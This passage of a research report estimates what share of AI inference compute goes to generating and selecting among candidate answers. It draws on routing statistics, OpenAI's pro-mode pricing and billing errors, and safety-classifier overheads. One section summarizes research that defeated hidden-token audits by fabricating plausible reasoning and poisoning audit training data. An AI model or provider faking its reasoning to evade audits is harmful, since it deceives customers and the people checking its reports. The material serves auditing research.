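The Data API counts tokens using each provider's own tokenizer, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one company's model and 120 for another's. This is a minor problem when comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, but a larger one when calculating either model's share of a total that comes mostly from Chinese models.

### What the statistics leave out

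Aubakirova and colleagues call their dataset "a representative lens" on how people use language models. But OpenRouter cautions that its rankings describe traffic routed through its own service, "not the whole market", and don't cover usage on a provider's own API.

The caution seems justified, because OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or the Gemini app directly and companies that buy from OpenAI or Google under their own contracts. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. In the study's data, proprietary models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025, but by mid-2026 Asplund attributed more than half of OpenRouter's usage to Chinese open-source models. Customers moving to cheaper models are probably less willing than most to pay for a pro version, so pro models could have a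 much larger share of traffic in OpenAI's own products.

OpenRouter's rankings also exclude requests that a user or app keeps private. We don't know how many such requests there are, or whether these customers use selection more often than others.

Routing statistics reveal little about selection inside a provider's service, because the router receives only one reply and whatever token counts the provider reports. Like Google's totals, those counts may leave out discarded candidates. This applies to every model in the ranking, not just the pro versions.

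When customers run selection themselves, OpenRouter counts the tokens, but the requests look like any others. Suppose the ranking's 80.1 trillion tokens included best-of-5 on a tenth of all tasks, with checks that used almost no tokens. With p = 0.1 and m = 5, the selection share would be 0.4/1.4, or 29%. Extra candidates would account for about 23 trillion tokens, thousands of times Fusion's listed volume, but the published ranking would not distinguish them from other tokens.

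Companies can also run panels without OpenRouter. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a feature, also called Fusion, for a router that companies can operate themselves. It uses the same arrangement of a panel and a judge, and runs only when the company's routing rules select it or a request specifies it. These requests could appear in OpenRouter's statistics only if the company bought the underlying models through OpenRouter.

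## What prices and bills reveal

Routing statistics show roughly how often customers use OpenAI's pro models, but not how much compute each request takes. Prices give some indication of that compute. If a provider charges six times as much per token for the pro version of a model, it may be using six times as much compute per token, for example by generating six candidates and reporting the tokens of only one.

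### From price to compute

A price per token depends on the compute behind a request, the number of tokens the provider reports for it, and the provider's markup. Let k be the pro version's price per token divided by the ordinary version's. Let r be the same ratio for the tokens reported per request, and g the same ratio for the markup, meaning price divided by cost. A pro request then takes

k × r / g

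times as much compute as an ordinary one. This equals the compute multiple m only if all the extra work goes to candidates and checks.

Suppose the pro version of a model costs six times as much per token as the standard version. If both versions have the same markup and report equally many tokens, a pro request takes six times the compute. If the pro version has twice the markup, a pro request takes three times the compute. If the markups are equal but a pro request reports three times as many tokens, it takes eighteen times the compute. Providers publish their prices but not their markups, and only customers who have tried both versions know how the token counts compare.

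The markup can vary a lot, partly because customers pay more when capacity is scarce or they are in a hurry. OpenAI charges double for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode and half price in its slower Batch and Flex services, a fourfold range for one model that presumably uses the same operations per token. Fast mode may use more chip time, however, since it probably requires smaller batches. Competition also changes prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had been on sale for three weeks. OpenAI is unlikely to have reduced the compute needed to run the model by that much in that time.

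Longer reasoning mostly increases r rather than k, provided the company reports all the reasoning tokens. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. But OpenAI charges only 2 times the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, so length alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold difference.

### OpenAI's separate pro models

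Until GPT-5.5, OpenAI sold each pro version as a separate model with its own price. The table uses OpenAI's model pages for *o1-pro*, *o3-pro*, *GPT-5 pro*, *GPT-5.4 pro* and GPT-5.5 Pro, and TestingCatalog for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Pro model | Version date | Pro price, input / output | Ordinary input price | k, from input prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $150 / $600 | $15 | 10 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | $20 / $80 | $2 | 10 |
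| GPT-5 pro | October 2025 | $15 / $120 | $1.25 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21 / $168 | $1.75 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 pro | March 2026 | $30 / $180 | $2.50 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | $30 / $180 | $5 | 6 |

(All prices are per million tokens.)

The ordinary GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A customer's bill on OpenAI's developer forum matches these rates exactly, at $0.123345 for 93 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore cost six times as much for both input and output.

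The fall in k from 12 to 6 is a good reason not to treat k as a measure of compute. OpenAI kept the pro price the same between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but doubled the ordinary price, which halved the ratio. GPT-5.5 Pro may have done half as much extra work per token, or OpenAI may simply have kept a pro price that customers already accepted. Capacity also seems to have become scarcer, since OpenAI cut the rate limit for its highest usage tier from 30 million tokens a minute with GPT-5.4 pro to 4 million with GPT-5.5 Pro.

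The input prices are also hard to explain by compute. Since candidates can share one reading of the prompt, best-of-6 should raise the cost of output much more than the cost of input. OpenAI multiplied both prices by 12 for GPT-5.2 Pro and by 6 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and it gave no discount for cached input on GPT-5.5 Pro. It seems to have applied one multiple to the whole price list. A sixfold price is consistent with best-of-6, but also with two candidates and three times the markup.

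### Pro mode since GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI made pro a setting that customers can turn on for an ordinary model. According to its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI adds up the tokens from all the work behind a pro answer and charges the model's ordinary price for them. The price ratio k is now 1, and the extra work should appear in r. The older pro models keep their own prices.

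Later models have kept this arrangement. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists pro mode among GPT-6's features. OpenRouter's batch price for GPT-6 Astra in pro mode is $5 for input and $25 for output. That is half of Astra's standard $10 and $50, the same discount that ordinary batch requests get. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* set the price of GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. The reasoning guide lists pro mode as available on "GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models", which probably includes GPT-6.2, though that passage doesn't name it.

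The names can still mislead anyone comparing prices. On OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT, "GPT-6 Pro" costs $10 and $50, five times as much as "GPT-6" at $2 and $10. GPT-6 Pro costs more because it runs on Astra, while GPT-6 runs on Sol, a cheaper model. We can't infer from the price difference how many candidates either one generates.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes pro mode as applying "more model work" before returning a single final answer. The company does not say in either guide that this work includes generating several candidates and choosing one, and adding up the tokens would make sense whether or not it does.

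The new scheme makes it more plausible that the old prices covered uncounted work. GPT-5.5 Pro cost six times as much per reported token, and OpenRouter tells customers that a typical request in GPT-5.6 Sol's pro mode costs "several times more" than the same request in standard mode. If the two work in a similar way, OpenAI may now charge for the same extra work through the number of tokens instead of the price per token. But it could also have redesigned pro mode at the same time.

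### A paired test

Because both modes now have the same price per token, a customer can estimate the compute multiple by running the same prompts in each and comparing the reported usage. Both runs should use the same model and reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks).

The invented example below uses a prompt of 1,000 tokens. In standard mode, the model produces 5,000 output tokens, of which 800 are the visible answer and the rest are reasoning. One possible pro mode generates four candidates of this size. A judge model then reads the prompt and the four visible answers, 4,200 tokens in all, and writes a 500-token verdict. Another possible pro mode generates a single chain of thought about four times as long as the one in standard mode.

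| Reported usage | Standard mode | Pro mode with four candidates and a judge | Pro mode with one longer chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 8,200 | 1,000 |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 20,500 | 20,500 |
| All tokens | 6,000 | 28,700 | 21,500 |
| Output compared with standard | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| All tokens compared with standard | 1 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Cost at $4 input and $20 output | $0.104 | $0.443 | $0.414 |

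With four candidates, the ratio of all tokens to one candidate's tokens matches the formula m = N(1 + v). Each candidate uses 6,000 tokens and the judge uses 4,700, or 1,175 per candidate, so v is about 0.2 and m is about 4.8. If the model processes the prompt once for all four candidates, the compute corresponds to 25,700 tokens and the ratio is 4.3.

A customer can't tell selection from longer reasoning by output tokens alone, since both versions of pro mode produce 20,500. Input tokens might show the difference, because a judge has to read the candidates and each candidate may add another reading of the prompt, whereas a single chain reads the prompt once. This would work only if OpenAI counts the internal reading in the reported input, and its guide is not explicit about that. The customer should also turn off tools, because search results and repeated tool calls add input in either mode.

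Answers to the same prompt vary in length, so the test needs many prompts and several runs of each. The selection share should be calculated from the ratio of the two totals for token usage, rather than the average of the ratios for each prompt. If one prompt goes from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 and another from 20,000 to 40,000, the average ratio is 6, but total usage rises only from 21,000 to 50,000, a factor of 2.4.

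OpenAI recommends that customers compare the two modes on the same tasks, including total tokens and cost, so some customers probably have these figures, but none seems to have published them. The closest thing to a result is OpenRouter's "several times more", which implies several times as many tokens because the prices per token are equal. If "several" means between three and eight, 67–88% of the compute in a pro request is additional work. Selection could take at most that share, and could take none if pro mode only reasons for longer.

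### A billing complaint that looked like selection

The paired test relies on providers reporting usage correctly, but in July 2026 a customer found evidence that OpenAI wasn't doing so. The customer, Ben_B, reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that OpenAI had billed for about nine times as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 had generated. The requests used standard mode, with no tools or extra agents.

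Ben_B runs a website where language models play chess, so every request asks for a single move and the visible answer is only a few characters. In the worst case, OpenAI's service returned the move d1d4 and reported 21,064 reasoning tokens, but counted 466,818 output tokens. Over two days, OpenAI charged about $320 for such requests, which should have cost about $36 by Ben_B's count.

The excess had a regular pattern. GPT-5.6 returns its hidden reasoning in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. After each block, the billing system appeared to add the running total of all the reasoning so far, when it should have added only the new block. At the end it added the correct total as well. For three full blocks, the running totals are 512, 1,024 and 1,536, which add up to 3,072. Adding the correct total of 1,536 gives 4,608, or three times the true amount. In general, with R reasoning tokens in n equal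 blocks,

billed output = visible answer + R + R(n + 1)/2

Because n grows with R, doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the bill once there are many blocks.

Another user, dogleg, reproduced the problem on GPT-5.6 Luna. A completed request had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven blocks and a four-character answer. If that answer counts as four tokens, the formula gives 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124, the number OpenAI reported. A third user sent the same prompt to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Both models stopped at 4,096 reasoning tokens, but OpenAI recorded 18,586 output tokens for Sol and charged about four and a half times as much.

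From the bill alone, this would look like candidate selection, because a service that generated nine candidates and showed one could produce the same ninefold excess. Ben_B argued that the extra tokens couldn't be real, partly because they would imply a speed of about 2,000 tokens a second, when the reasoning counts implied 60 to 92. But about 27 parallel chains at 75 tokens a second each would reach that speed. Ben_B also pointed to a request by dogleg that stopped at its limit of 16,384 tokens while reporting 273,250. Parallel chains could also explain this if the limit applied to each chain separately. The formula is stronger evidence that the extra tokens weren't real, because independent candidates vary in length and their total would be unlikely to match a sum of running totals so closely across hundreds of requests.

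An even larger bill fits the same pattern. In the August forum thread *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a customer reported paying $250 for one request with 16 million output tokens, although the reasoning had stopped at its limit of 128,000. That limit equals 250 blocks of 512 tokens, and adding up the running total after each block gives 16.06 million. The customer used the Flex service, which charges half of GPT-5.6 Sol's $30 per million output tokens, so those tokens would cost $241.

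An OpenAI employee asked for the request IDs in July and passed the case to a specialist support team. Someone in the thread later wrote that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had "made some improvements". By early August, OpenAI had not confirmed a fix or refunds in the thread, and its changelog had no entry on the problem up to 7 August. Customers in the August thread complained that the company had closed their support tickets.

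Such an error could badly distort a paired test. Suppose pro mode only lengthens the reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 30,000. Under the faulty accounting, billed tokens would rise from about 113,000 to 924,000, a factor of 8.2 instead of 3. Anyone running the test should therefore check in standard mode that output tokens equal reasoning tokens plus the visible answer, and include a control model whose bills are known to pass this check.

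Customers can't easily check past bills for such errors. Another forum user noted in *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2* that OpenAI's usage exports give totals per model for periods of a minute or longer, without request IDs. A customer with many requests would have to save the usage data from every response to find the wrong one. Bills can also exceed reported usage. *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, a customer's post from April 2026, describes a $185.99 charge for output when the reported number of output tokens was zero. OpenAI may have billed for work it later discarded or for work it never did.

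### Auditing hidden tokens

Researchers had warned about this kind of problem a year earlier, though they were mostly concerned with deliberate overcharging. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The provider can report a false number or pad the reasoning with irrelevant text. The paper also discusses call inflation, the equivalent for services in which agents make many calls to a model.

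The paper proposes that auditors check whether hidden tokens contribute substantively to the final output. An auditor who applied this test literally could mistake honest best-of-10 sampling for padding, because the nine losing candidates add nothing to the text of the winner. Yet comparing them with the winner may be why the user gets a better answer.

*CoIn* (2025) lets an outside auditor check the number of hidden reasoning tokens without seeing the reasoning itself, and gives a score for detecting low-effort padding. This matters because reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), needs less cooperation from the provider because it predicts how much reasoning a request should have taken from the prompt and answer alone. A bill far above the prediction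 suggests inflation. If the prediction assumes a single chain of thought, best-of-10 would look like roughly tenfold inflation. PALACE might therefore help find hidden candidates, but it couldn't distinguish them from longer reasoning or a false count.

Both methods can fail against a provider that tries to evade them. In *Token Inflation* (2026), researchers got past CoIn by reusing or fabricating plausible blocks of reasoning, and inflated token counts by an average of 1,469% without detection. They manipulated PALACE by rewriting answers, inserting trigger tokens and corrupting the training data that the provider supplies. They conclude that more transparency can't guarantee accurate counts while the provider controls the evidence. An audit of selection would be limited in the same way, because a dishonest provider could invent losing candidates as easily as it invents reasoning.

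### How billing affects the incentive to select

Providers can have financial reasons to use more or less compute than their customers would choose. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that when a provider charges a fixed price per token, its revenue rises in proportion to the number of tokens it reports. The same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider could earn more by reporting a division with more tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers also have an incentive to choose strategically how much inference compute they actually use, and studies the effect on social welfare. It proposes a remedy resembling a procurement auction, in which providers compete on quality as well as price.

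OpenAI's two pro schemes create different incentives for selection. If GPT-5.5 Pro generated candidates without reporting their tokens, each extra candidate added to OpenAI's costs but not its revenue, so the company had a reason to generate as few as would keep customers satisfied. In the new pro mode, OpenAI charges the standard price, including its usual margin, for each extra candidate, so it has a financial reason to generate more until customers stop paying for the improvement. A price ratio from the old scheme could therefore be a poor guide to how much selection happens under the new one.

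Subscriptions are more like the old scheme, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many candidates the service generates. A company can limit what it spends on extra candidates by offering an expensive mode only on certain plans and capping its use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists GPT-6 Pro for the $100 and $200 Pro plans and for Business and Enterprise. The cheaper Plus plan doesn't include GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chat, according to OpenAI's help page on Astra, and the model's message limits vary by plan.

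### What usage caps can bound

A usage cap on a mode sets an upper limit on the affected-request share p. Suppose that 1% of a service's users have access to a pro mode, each can send 100 pro messages a month, and the average user sends 100 requests a month in total. Even if everyone with access reaches the cap, pro mode handles at most 1% of requests. With a compute multiple of 5, the selection share is then at most 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%. But people use pro mode for hard questions. If those requests would have taken ten times as much compute as other requests even without pro mode, the limit rises to 0.4/1.49, or 27%.

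The same calculation would work for Google's Deep Think, xAI's Grok Heavy and similar modes, using each company's caps and the number of people on each plan. Both figures are necessary, because a cap of 100 messages per person allows far more total use with ten million people than with a thousand.

The published API limits are too high to help. A single customer in OpenAI's highest usage tier can use up to 4 million GPT-5.5 Pro tokens a minute, or about 40 billion a week, which is 14 times the model's weekly volume on all of OpenRouter in June 2026. Limits also apply only to modes that a company offers by name. If OpenAI generated two candidates for some ordinary requests and kept one, neither the limits on GPT-6 Pro nor its price would reveal it.

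## What developers say about sampling and checking

Developers sometimes explain what happens between a customer's question and the answer, which price lists don't show. OpenAI describes its pro modes in guides for programmers and in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published what they spend on checking answers for misuse, and Google has measured the energy its Gemini app uses per prompt.

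### OpenAI's pro modes

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the pro version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Test-time compute means inference compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way.

The word "parallel" implies that several pieces of work run at the same time, so one longer chain of thought can't be the whole explanation. The service could be generating ten complete answers, then using a reward model to pick one, taking a vote, or merging them into a new answer. It could also be splitting the problem into ten parts. Only picking and voting would count toward the selection share.

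The table sorts OpenAI's descriptions by how much they reveal.

| What OpenAI states | Mode | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among candidates | None of these modes | – |
| Synthesis | Multi-agent feature for GPT-5.6 (beta) | One model coordinates several subagents and synthesizes their results |
| Parallel compute, with no mechanism | GPT-5 pro in ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Pro | The ordinary model with "parallel test time compute" |
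| More compute, with no mechanism | o1-pro, o3-pro | The model "uses more compute to think harder" |
| More compute, with no mechanism | Pro mode for GPT-5.6 | "More model work" before a single final answer |

A mode's place in the table can depend on which document we read. OpenAI's developer page describes GPT-5.5 Pro in the same words it uses for o3-pro, and only the system card mentions parallel compute. So a product page's silence about a mechanism is poor evidence that the mode lacks one. The o1-pro and o3-pro modes may also have used parallel compute, since the GPT-5 card lists o3 Pro as the predecessor of GPT-5's pro version. When o1 pro mode was new, *Higher Reasoning*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the algorithm behind it.

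OpenAI offers o3-pro, one of its older models, only through its Responses API, to support "multi-turn model interactions before responding". This phrase could refer to a judge model reading several candidate answers, or to a model making a series of tool calls.

The multi-agent description uses "synthesize" in a slightly different sense from ours. OpenAI recommends the feature for tasks that divide cleanly into independent workstreams, so each subagent would normally do a different part of the job rather than write a competing candidate answer.

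Other statements describe a single chain of thought, though their wording resembles selection among candidate answers. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says its reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. OpenAI also recommends GPT-5.6's highest reasoning effort for tasks that need more "exploration and verification".

### Clues about the current pro mode

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 doesn't call pro mode "parallel", so we can't be sure that it works as GPT-5.5 Pro did. However, OpenAI treats pro mode and reasoning effort as independent settings. Customers can already get longer reasoning by choosing among several effort levels, so a second setting that only lengthened the chain of thought would be largely redundant. Pro mode therefore probably does something else as well.

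In its advice on writing prompts, OpenAI also tells customers that in pro mode they don't need to ask the model to "think harder" or to generate several candidate answers. OpenAI may say this because pro mode already generates several, or simply because such requests don't help.

The time that requests take is less informative than it looks. According to OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page, a typical request in pro mode takes much longer than the same request to ordinary Astra. If pro mode generated its candidates one after another, or wrote one long chain, we would expect this. Parallel candidates might seem to take no extra time, but the service has to wait for the slowest of them before it can compare them all. Suppose the time to write one candidate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. The expected time for the slowest of N candidates is then

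1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N minutes

With ten candidates, this comes to 2.9 minutes, not counting time for the judge, so ten parallel candidates could take about three times as long as one.

A customer could test whether pro mode runs chains in parallel by dividing the reported output tokens by the time taken. If standard mode generates 75 tokens a second, and a two-minute request in pro mode has a reported output of 20,500 tokens, the average speed is 171 tokens a second. At the standard speed, at least three chains must have run at once for part of that time. This assumes that the token counts are right and that OpenAI doesn't run pro mode on faster hardware. The test wouldn't show whether the service selected one of the answers or merged them.

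All of this concerns OpenAI. Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok Heavy also offer more compute for hard questions, but they could work quite differently from OpenAI's products, so OpenAI's wording isn't evidence about them.

### Tests that don't match what users receive

Developers also sample and check answers when they evaluate a model, which is easy to confuse with what they do for users. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations that represented recent GPT-5.4 traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic system to label the results. Each conversation then had two answers to the same message and a model's judgment of the new one, but OpenAI used these to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would break its rules, not to choose a reply to send. We exclude this compute from our count because it is part of development.

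Another example is the fact-checking in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI's o3 model listed all the factual claims in an answer and sorted them into batches of ten. A separate instance of o3 then checked each batch using web search. An answer with 30 claims needs four calls to o3, one to list the claims and three to check them. If OpenAI checked live candidates this way, the verification ratio v could easily exceed 1, and most of the selection compute might go to verification. OpenAI reports the procedure only as an evaluation, so we can't use it to estimate v for deployed products.

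With pro modes, users may instead receive answers that the tests didn't cover. OpenAI didn't rerun its GPT-5 safety evaluations with parallel compute because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies". It mostly took the same position for GPT-5.5, but tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately in cases where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks.

Whether the ordinary results are good proxies depends on the mechanism. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer 1% of the time. If the service generates ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The rate that users see could then range from almost zero, if the verifier always rejects such answers, to 9.6%, if it always prefers them. This calculation wouldn't apply if the service used one longer chain of thought instead. OpenAI presumably knows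 which mechanism it uses, but readers of the card can't check its judgment.

### Selection in ordinary answers

A company could also select among several answers in its standard mode without disclosing it. OpenAI's description of its safeguards is weak evidence that it doesn't do this with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says misuse classifiers run while the model is writing, and the service sometimes pauses for several seconds partway through an answer while they review it. If a user is already reading the first paragraph when the pause comes, the service can't have chosen that answer by comparing it with other complete answers.

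This argument has two gaps. The service could generate several hidden chains of thought and choose the best one before it starts writing the visible answer. Also, some customers' software waits for the whole answer before showing anything, which would give the service time to compare complete candidates.

The GPT-5 card also describes a router that sends each ChatGPT request to either a fast model or a reasoning model. The router selects a model before there are any answers to choose from, so its compute isn't part of the selection share.

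### What output checks cost

Developers disclose more about output checks for misuse and dangerous behavior. These checks don't count toward the selection share, but the published figures are useful because a reward model works similarly, by reading an answer and producing a score.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers for detecting misuse, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute of running the model. The team reduced this overhead by building them from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure assumes an efficient implementation with prompt caching, so a less efficient deployment would use more compute. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog puts the overhead of using Haiku to screen Sonnet at about 25%.

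Anthropic later cut the cost to about 1%. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a cheap probe first examines all traffic using numbers that the model has already computed while writing. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive classifier. If the probe costs a fraction a of the model's own compute, the second classifier costs b, and the probe sends it a fraction f of exchanges, the average overhead is

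a + f × b

For example, if the probe is nearly free and the second classifier costs 25%, sending it 4% of exchanges adds 1%.

Between these versions, Anthropic tried a single classifier that read the question and answer together, which required a "50% increase in compute". This could mean 50% of the model's own compute, or 50% more than the 23.7% the earlier classifiers used, or about 36%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than that classifier. That would be 1.3% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, so the published figures fit both readings.

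The fall from 23.7% to 1% may be partly due to a change of model rather than better engineering, because the same check takes a smaller percentage of a larger model's compute. Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the original classifiers screened a different model.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. An internal model called Safety Reasoner reads OpenAI's policies and reasons about whether content breaks them. It examines images and video in steps as they are generated and can block them partway through. In areas such as biology, smaller classifiers first select the content it reviews.

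The 16% is a maximum for unnamed launches. OpenAI often uses stricter policies and more checking when a product is new, so the average over a product's lifetime could be much lower. OpenAI also doesn't define "total compute", though it most naturally means the compute used to serve the product.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a second figure. It estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models for dangerous behavior took roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. That inference included training and evaluation runs, which we exclude from our denominator. A company spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* linked the monitoring compute to internal research.

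Two weeks later, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't give a percentage.

These numbers use different denominators. An overhead of 20% means 20 units of checking for every 100 units of generation, or 16.7% of the combined total. OpenAI's 16% appears to be a share of the total, which would equal an overhead of 19%. The last column below puts all the figures on the same basis.

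| Check | Published figure | Share of generation and checking combined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first misuse classifiers | 23.7% extra | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 25% extra | 20% |
| Anthropic's classifier for questions and answers together | 50% increase, base unclear | 26–33% |
| Anthropic's later system | About 1% extra | 1% |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning | Up to 16% of total compute | Up to 16% |
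| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Roughly 20% of the monitored compute | 17% |

An outsider who mistook Safety Reasoner for a verifier in candidate selection could therefore overestimate the selection share by up to 16 percentage points.

The Anthropic figures also give plausible values for v. If a reward model used about as much compute as the first classifiers, v would be 0.237, and best-of-10 would have a compute multiple of 10 × 1.237 = 12.4. With a lightweight probe and v = 0.01, the multiple would be 10.1. If 1% of requests were affected, the selection share would be 10.2% with the reward model and 8.3% with the probe. The 24-fold difference in verification compute changes the share by only about two percentage points because the nine extra candidates take most of the compute. This assumes that judging quality takes about as much compute as detecting misuse. A judge model that reasons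 at length would use considerably more.

Output checks also increase the total compute used to calculate selection's share. The imaginary provider in the opening section used 11,000 units of compute, of which 1,000, or 9.1%, went to selection. If monitoring adds 20% to all of this compute, the total rises to 13,200 and selection's share falls to 7.6%. But 200 of the added units go to monitoring candidates and checks that exist only because of selection. If we count those units as selection, the share returns to 9.1%.

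The published percentages show that both companies can measure the compute used for some checks separately from the compute used to generate answers. A verifier that runs as a separate model should be just as easy to measure. Extra candidates are harder to separate because they come from the same model as the answer the user receives. For pro mode, however, OpenAI already adds up the tokens from all the work behind each request to bill for them.

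### What Google's energy figure includes

An energy measurement should include discarded candidates and verifier calls, as should a full account of computing costs. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025.

The team identified every language model behind the app's answers, including the smaller models that help the main ones with "scoring, ranking, classification, and other prompt routing tasks". It matched each model to the machines running it, measured their power, and divided each model's energy by the number of user prompts. If Google had generated five candidates for a prompt, this method would have counted the energy for all five as energy for one prompt.

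The phrase "other prompt routing tasks" suggests that the scoring and ranking models judge prompts, or the models that could answer them, rather than finished answers. If so, the mention of these models isn't first-hand evidence of selection, which OpenAI's documents also lack. Elsworth and colleagues don't explain further. They break down the 0.24 watt-hours by hardware (0.14 for AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, and 0.02 each for idle machines and data-center overhead) but give no separate figure for the supporting models.

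Google's energy use for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If Google had moved that prompt from one candidate to best-of-5 during the year, everything else would have had to become about 165 times more efficient. Such a change is therefore unlikely, but the trend can't show whether Google was already selecting among candidates in May 2024 or started after May 2025.

The median also obscures the small number of prompts that used a disproportionate amount of energy, some of which had very high token counts. The team chose it over the mean for that reason. To calculate the median, it averaged the energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, from lowest to highest, and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt.

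Those prompts matter most for our purpose. Suppose 95% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other 5% go to a separate mode that uses ten times as much because of selection. The published median would stay at 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would rise to 0.348, and selection would account for 31% of all the energy.

A mean would be more useful if we also knew how much energy the same prompts would have used without selection. Elsworth and colleagues cite two figures for ChatGPT, but these are too uncertain for that comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt in 2025, and the research organization Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 for a typical prompt. If a single answer used 0.3 watt-hours and selection explained the whole difference, selection would take 12% of the energy. But Altman didn't explain what his average covers, and published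 estimates of energy per prompt differ by a factor of ten. An error that large in the 0.3 figure would be much greater than the 0.04 watt-hour difference between the two.

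## Studies of systems whose sampling and checking can be observed

Google's energy figure combines every model behind an answer, so outsiders can't separate the energy used for checking from that used for writing. Researchers who run open models on their own machines can measure both. Their experiments give values of v and m for known selection methods, and logs from coding agents show which stages use the most tokens.

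### How the type of verifier sets v

A reward model reads each candidate once and outputs a number. By the 2PT rule, a model uses about as many operations to read a token as to write one, so if the reward model reads the whole candidate,

v ≈ verifier's parameters / generator's parameters

If it reads only half of the candidate's tokens, v is half as large.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, paired a generator of 32 billion parameters with a reward model of 1.5 billion, a size ratio of 0.047. They calculated that generating 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, took 2.0 × 10^16 operations and scoring them took 4.1 × 10^14, so v was 0.02. They removed the generator's reasoning from the solutions before scoring them, which may be why v was less than half the size ratio.

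Some reward models take more compute than this. In one experiment in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a verifier with 7 billion parameters guides a generator with 3 billion, a ratio of 2.3. Another of the paper's verifiers is a probe with 19 million parameters, which would have a ratio of 0.006 with a generator of 3 billion.

Judge models use more compute because they generate text. Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, a judge built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. Heimdall reasons at length about each solution before giving a verdict. Checking each of the 32 solutions once took 3.1 × 10^16 operations, so v was 1.55, and most of the compute went to checking. Some methods run many checks and average the verdicts. In one experiment by Singhi and colleagues, each check could be twice as long as a solution, and each solution received up to 32 checks,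 so v could reach 64.

Test suites run on ordinary processors and use no model compute, so v is about zero if the tests already exist. If a model has to write them, it can write one set for all the candidates. For example, if it writes 1,500 tokens of tests for four programs of 3,000 tokens each, v is 1,500/12,000, or 0.125.

The last column below shows what these values would mean for best-of-8:

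| Verifier | v | m with eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test suite | About 0 | 8 |
| Reward model of 1.5 billion parameters, generator of 32 billion | 0.02 | 8.2 |
| Tests that a model writes once for all candidates (invented example, adjusted to eight programs) | 0.06 | 8.5 |
| Judge the size of the generator, one check per candidate | 1.55 | 20.4 |
| Reward model of 7 billion parameters, generator of 3 billion (from size alone) | 2.3 | 26.7 |
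| Judge the size of the generator, 32 long checks per candidate | 64 | 520 |

These multiples are in operations. Montgomery and colleagues also timed the work on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

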